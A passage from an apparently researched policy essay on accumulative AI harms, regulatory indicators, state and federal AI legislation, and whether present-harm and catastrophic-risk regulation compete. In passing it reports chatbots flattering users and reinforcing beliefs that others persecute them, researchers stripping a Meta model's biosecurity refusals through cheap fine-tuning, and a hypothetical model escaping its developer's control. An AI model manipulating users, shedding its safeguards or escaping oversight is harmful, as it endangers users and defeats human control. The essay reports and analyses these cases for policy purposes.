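| 130 | $130 million | 1,560 |

The middle column shows a linear response, in which each extra failure adds the same harm. The last column shows a threshold response. An increase from 50 failures a week to 90 creates no backlog, but an increase from 90 to 110 leaves 520 failures unrepaired by the end of the year, and the backlog keeps growing. An official who had watched the first increase might reasonably but wrongly expect the second to be just as manageable.

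Declining trust in elections could add up to a catastrophe. A country can cope with some voters who doubt every result, but it is in much more trouble once there are enough of them for a losing candidate to stay in office.

Feedback is another way for harms to interact. Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average, as when one power station shuts down and overloads its neighbours. The expected total from a single failure is

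1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r),

provided that r is less than 1. When r is 0.5, the total is 2. When r is 0.9, it is 10, and when r is 0.95, it is 20. A change of 0.05 therefore matters far more in a fragile system than in a robust one. If r reaches 1, the failures can keep spreading until somebody stops them or nothing is left to fail. Resistance and repair work by lowering r, which is why Jedlička's objection matters so much.

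Slow harms can also reduce resilience, the largest shock a society can recover from. Suppose a country can recover from any shock up to size R, and the yearly chance of a larger one is 1/R². If R is 10, the chance of an unrecoverable shock is 1% a year. If slow harms cut R to 5, the chance rises to 4%, even though the shocks have not changed. This is the closest of the three to Kasirzadeh's scenario.

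The numbers are invented, and they show only that small harms could together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody knows whether any real society is near such a threshold. Kasirzadeh does not estimate one and lists testing these feedback models against data as future work.

Small harms can make a society stronger. A company that suffers a minor break-in may fix the flaw before a worse attacker finds it, and people who fall for one fake may check the next. Kulveit and colleagues call such learned defences cultural "antibodies", but worry that AI will create new problems faster than people develop antibodies to them.

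### The social media analogy

Much of the case for taking slow harms seriously comes from experience with social media. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) propose that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this the "Trajectory Neglect Thesis".

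Someone might repeatedly ask a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read only one would find nothing wrong. Over many conversations, though, the chatbot may learn which explanations the user likes and make the alternatives harder to consider. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) similarly argues that a chatbot gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so testing single answers before launch can miss the danger.

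Li and colleagues do not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful. Repetition helps people learn, and one study they cite found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. They also do not rank slow harms above existential threats.

The research on social media supports their argument only in part. In one study they describe, people whose angry moral posts won approval were more likely to post outrage later, which is the kind of feedback their argument depends on. But the study measured what people wrote, not how angry they were. In another, social media use was associated with better moods for some teenagers, worse moods for others and little change for the rest, and the researchers could not show that it caused any of these outcomes.

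Experiments that changed people's use of social media have had mixed results. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants became slightly happier and less polarised, but knew less about the news. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some users a chronological feed for three months in 2020. This changed what they saw but had no significant effect on how polarised they were.

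Like the experiments on trust in news, these could not detect a slow harm to a whole society. So the results don't refute the thesis, but they are a poor basis for assuming that social media did great cumulative damage and that AI will do the same.

The direct evidence on chatbots is also mixed. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial that assigned people to different types of chatbot and conversation and found no significant effects on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have done so because they were already struggling. In a three-week study, flattering chatbots affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact.

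The Trajectory Neglect Thesis is convincing as advice about testing, because acceptable answers to a thousand different people are weak evidence about a thousand answers to one person. Whether those repeated answers harm that person is a separate question, and researchers have so far followed people for weeks rather than years.

### What regulators could observe

Kasirzadeh recommends separate monitors for different sectors that share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that no single bank can see. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, the major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. The last is a weak measure of AI's influence because laws were growing longer before anyone used AI to write them.

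One measure already exists for chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might undermine a user's judgement, for example by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but were much more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Milder and severe cases combined became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm.

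Like OpenAI's counts of distressed users, the rise is hard to interpret. People may have begun asking Claude about more personal matters, which would raise the total even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same. Figures broken down by topic would therefore be more useful. The study also measured only the potential for harm, since it could not track what users did next.

To test the accumulative argument itself, a regulator would need indicators of resilience and reversibility as well as harm:

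| Indicator | Baseline | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US income | About 60% | A steady fall as AI does more work | No fall although AI does much more work |
| Severe cases in chatbot conversations | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | A rise within each topic | No rise, or a fall after companies make changes |
| Time to recover from similar outages | Not yet collected | Slower recovery in several sectors at once | Recovery as fast as before, or faster |
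| Time a public agency needs to replace an AI system | Not yet collected | Longer each year | Still short although the agency uses more AI |

Recovery time may be the most useful of these, because it can reveal lost resilience before a disaster does. Ecologists have found that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. A regulator could record how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to restore service after outages of similar size. A slowdown in one sector might only reflect a shortage of engineers, but slowdowns in most sectors, among the organisations that rely most on AI, would be much stronger evidence of lost resilience.

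The last indicator addresses the claim that lost influence can't be restored. Once a year, a tax office or benefits agency could run for a week without its main AI system and publish which services it could still provide. If staff could no longer do the work, the agency would find out, while it could still hire and train people, that it had lost the ability to stop using the system.

Regulators should also track harm outside the companies they regulate. Paz (2025) warns in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that rules often move harm to places nobody monitors. If large companies removed flattering chatbots from their apps and users moved to unregulated ones, the official figures would improve, but those users would be no better off.

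It is hard to find evidence against the accumulative argument because it is compatible with so many outcomes. A system near a threshold can look healthy, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to boom while people lose control of it. Supporters of the argument could therefore dismiss good news as misleading. To avoid this, they could publish a prediction, such as a fall in labour's share of income to 50% by 2032 or a doubling of recovery times, and agree to lower their estimate of the risk if it doesn't happen.

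## Whether the two aims compete or support each other

Kasirzadeh argues that slow harms can contribute to a catastrophe. If so, reducing them also reduces catastrophic risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. But governments have limited time and money, and many people treat the two aims as competing.

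A common complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from immediate issues, but could not rule out a catastrophe. The opposite worry is that lawmakers busy with deepfakes and chatbots will not address catastrophic risk until it is too late.

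This debate divides harms by when they occur, not by whether they are diffuse or come from targeted attacks. The Lords' list of near-term risks includes cyberattacks and terrorist content as well as disinformation, so someone who wants to put present harms first may still favour rules against attackers.

### The distraction experiments

The best direct test of the complaint is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through a survey platform, balanced for ideology and gender, for three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

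Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group:

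| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

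The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four false alarms. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third study did not reproduce the drop, and its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes one that large.

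Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. So the experiments are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but they cannot show what years of such coverage would do.

The survey findings also can't show whether the two aims compete in a legislature. A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10 without giving anything up, but a committee that spends a day on pathogens has one day fewer for chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open how institutions divide funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A better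 test would give legislative staff different briefings and then ask them to divide a fixed number of hearing days between the two kinds of harm.

### What states have legislated on

Counts of state bills give little sign that catastrophes have taken over the agenda. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted that year's bills by subject:

| Subject | Share of state AI bills |
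|---|---|
| Government use of AI | 14.6% |
| High-risk automated decisions | 11.7% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| AI safety | 5.4% |
| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |

Even if every bill under "AI safety" dealt with catastrophe, those bills and the frontier bills would make up only 8.3% of the total. A bill count is a crude measure of effort, because it gives a bill that sets up a study group the same weight as SB 53. But the laws that passed in 2026 show a similar pattern. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots and similar products. Only Illinois was about to enact a full frontier model law, while Connecticut adopted just the whistleblower protections.

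States are also considering more AI bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) put the 2026 figure above 1,500. Bills on present harms therefore multiplied in the same years that states began to legislate on catastrophes. ChatGPT's popularity probably drove both, so the figures don't prove that one helped the other, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that attention to catastrophes strongly distracts from present harms.

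Colorado's retreat from its AI Act, the biggest retreat from a law on present harms, also had other causes. In May 2026 the state replaced the act, which had required developers to take care to avoid discrimination, with a law that mainly requires notice and disclosure. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, attributes the change to legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the federal Justice Department joined.

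The ratio of fourteen chatbot laws to one frontier law is weak evidence of the opposite problem, that lawmakers neglect catastrophes in favor of present harms. A fourth state that copied SB 53 would mostly require the same few companies to publish the same documents again. A state's own chatbot law can protect its residents in a way that another state's law may not, because their attorney general can enforce it.

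### Competition for staff and money

The two aims are more likely to compete after a law has passed. In New York, for example, the attorney general enforces both the chatbot law and the RAISE Act. Suppose an attorney general has ten investigators who understand AI, and each can investigate 20 complaints a year about faked nudes or chatbots. If three of them spend the year checking whether a frontier developer followed its safety framework, the office investigates 60 fewer complaints.

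New York and Illinois reduce the conflict between the two aims by charging large frontier developers a share of the regulator's costs. The fees could pay for three more investigators, but the regulator may struggle to hire them because AI companies compete for people with the same skills and can usually pay more.

Federal spending raises the same question. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which writes voluntary AI standards, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It is unclear from the appropriation alone whether Congress would pay for this by cutting other consumer protection, such as the FTC's work on faked nudes, or with money it would never have spent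 on AI.

### Federal preemption

Congress can also set the two aims against each other through preemption, its power to override state law. Many members who might vote for a federal law on catastrophes want fewer state AI laws in return. Preemption could override many state laws that deal with present harms.

In 2025 Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected. According to an analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee before the vote, the moratorium would have suspended state protections for children and borrowers. That December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to explore withholding broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". His order listed kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including those on child safety and data centres.

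Brennen thinks the order may have steered states towards the subjects it protects. The number of states with new AI laws by July fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. But he found no clear link with party control or with how much broadband money a state could lose, and child safety was already popular. If the order did have this effect, it favoured some present harms over catastrophes, the reverse of the usual complaint.

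The White House's March 2026 recommendations for Congress would override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but keep some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The June draft was broader in one respect, because it would have suspended every state law on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

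Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). So did some people who wanted a federal law on catastrophes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

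After seven weeks of comments, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve laws that protect minors, general laws such as those on fraud, and rules about how people use AI. The difference between the two versions is clearest for particular state laws:

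| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Overridden for three years | Overridden |
| Tennessee's felony of knowingly training AI to give emotional support | Probably overridden, because it concerns training | Probably preserved, because it does not concern catastrophes |
| Chatbot duties that protect minors | Probably preserved if they concern only operation | Preserved |
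| Disclaimers on election deepfakes | Probably preserved | Preserved |

The narrower preemption won over at least one critic, the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. This suggests that the group objected less to regulating catastrophes than to what Congress would give up in exchange.

The new bill would also do more about catastrophes than the state laws it would replace. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safeguards continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The ordinary penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation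 could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

Supporters see the narrow focus as a strength. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would oversee the largest developers and most advanced models while avoiding a patchwork of state rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. A narrow bill gives companies fewer reasons to fight it and leaves states free to deal with faked nudes. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the bill's preemption of state rules and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

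A Senate draft revived the broader bargain in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. In November three House members released an outline of another bipartisan bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January.

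### Is it a false choice?

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) reject the idea that the two aims compete. They argue that serious AI harms of every kind require oversight at each stage, from design and training to deployment and later changes. Once a legislature has a law against present harms, it can amend that law when new dangers appear. Concern about catastrophes also attracts money and political support from people who might not otherwise care about privacy or discrimination.

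People who argue that the two aims support each other mainly cite red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal whether a model produces abusive text, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue at greater length for regulating AI as a technology instead of concentrating on its uses. They describe an experiment in which a Meta model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus, then answered after researchers spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards. Someone could remove safeguards against sexual images in much the same way, so a rule about when developers may release a model's weights could serve both aims.

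The argument is convincing about access and basic procedure. A regulator that can make a company hand over a model for testing can test it for more than one danger. But the tests need different experts, so the regulator has to pay biologists to check what a model knows about pathogens and clinicians to check how it responds to a suicidal teenager. Even with a shared testing programme, somebody must decide how many tests of each kind to run.

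Recent politics also counts against regulating all AI harms together. Colorado gave up most of its broad law, and IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found that broad laws had become even rarer as states turned to separate bills for different harms. California and New York now have both chatbot and frontier model laws because they passed them one at a time. That supports the professors' claim that the aims are compatible, but not their preference for a single system.

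In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach the more modest conclusion that work on bias and privacy should count as AI safety alongside work on terrorism or loss of control, and that each project should be judged on its merits. Funders would then not exclude a useful project because of its label, but projects would still compete for money, and funders would have to estimate how much harm each would avert.

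### Resilience instead of restrictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor focus on which kind of policy to use rather than which kind of harm to target. They argue that governments should prioritise resilience over restricting who can have powerful models. A model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. In a phishing attack, for instance, collecting public profiles and writing a persuasive email can each look innocent. They also warn that relying on a few companies to guard powerful models leaves society exposed if that protection fails.

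Many resilience measures work against both small and large attacks. If employees have to phone a colleague on a known number before sending money, they can stop a deepfake fraud however realistic the video is. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is better prepared for an attack by either a teenager with malware or a hostile government. Such measures also help when there is no attacker, as in the accidents with AI agents.

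Resilience protects people less well against an engineered pathogen. Countries can stockpile masks and develop vaccines faster, but many people could die before a vaccine is ready. Keeping help away from the attacker therefore matters more for this threat, and Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience is harder to defend.

Restrictions can also give defenders time to become resilient. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to replace vulnerable software, and downloadable models will match the hacking ability of a company's new model in seven. If the company restricts access to its model, attackers will have that ability for only the last five months of the work, rather than all 12 if the company releases it immediately.

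Developers bear much of the cost of restricting a model, while hospitals, banks and taxpayers pay for resilience. A government that relied on resilience alone would let developers leave even more of the cost of their products to others, which was Kolt's original complaint.

### Where shared tools fail

Some tools can serve both aims, but often only if legislators write them broadly enough:

| Tool | Diffuse harms and smaller attacks | Catastrophic harm |
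|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps if the threshold is low enough | Helps, especially if it covers near misses |
| Audits | Help if the auditor may look for these harms | Help |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps if it covers more than catastrophic dangers | Helps |
| Resilience | Helps | Helps against cyberattacks, less against pathogens |
| Labels and removal of content | Main use | Little help |
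| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Little help, except against cybercrime | Main use |

Incident reporting could serve both aims, but it can fail to cover widespread minor harms. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) improves on the state laws in one way, because a loss of control or a theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. But other harm would count only if it resulted from a catastrophic risk, which the bill, like the state laws, limits to single incidents with mass casualties or $1 billion of damage.

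Suppose that in one year a company's model contributes to 60 suicides in separate conversations, helps fraudsters steal $50,000 from each of 10,000 people ($500 million in total), and once escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone. The company would have to report only the escape, so the official record would include none of the deaths or financial losses.

Simply lowering the threshold could cause analysts to miss a warning about a pathogen among the many reports of common harms. If one user in 10,000 suffered a reportable harm each year, a chatbot with 800 million users would generate 80,000 reports a year. Ten analysts who each read five reports a day would get through about 11,000. Companies could instead report rare, severe incidents one by one and send quarterly counts of common harms, with a random sample of those cases for officials to check.

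If a state asked frontier developers for counts of smaller harms, they could argue that the FRONTIER Act preempts state rules on incident reporting. The state would have a good counterargument, since the act covers only reports about catastrophic risk, but it might have to defend its rule in court.

Audits have a similar gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors could see a company's unredacted records at any time, but they would be assessing its protection against catastrophe. An assessor who found evidence that one of the company's models encouraged self-harm would apparently have no duty to report it to anyone. Adding that duty would cost much less than a second audit, because the assessor would already have access to the records.

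Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest of these tools to use for both aims, because the government doesn't have to collect or read anything until somebody comes forward. But SB 53 protects only employees who report catastrophic dangers, so an employee who discovered that a company was hiding its figures on suicidal users might reasonably keep quiet.
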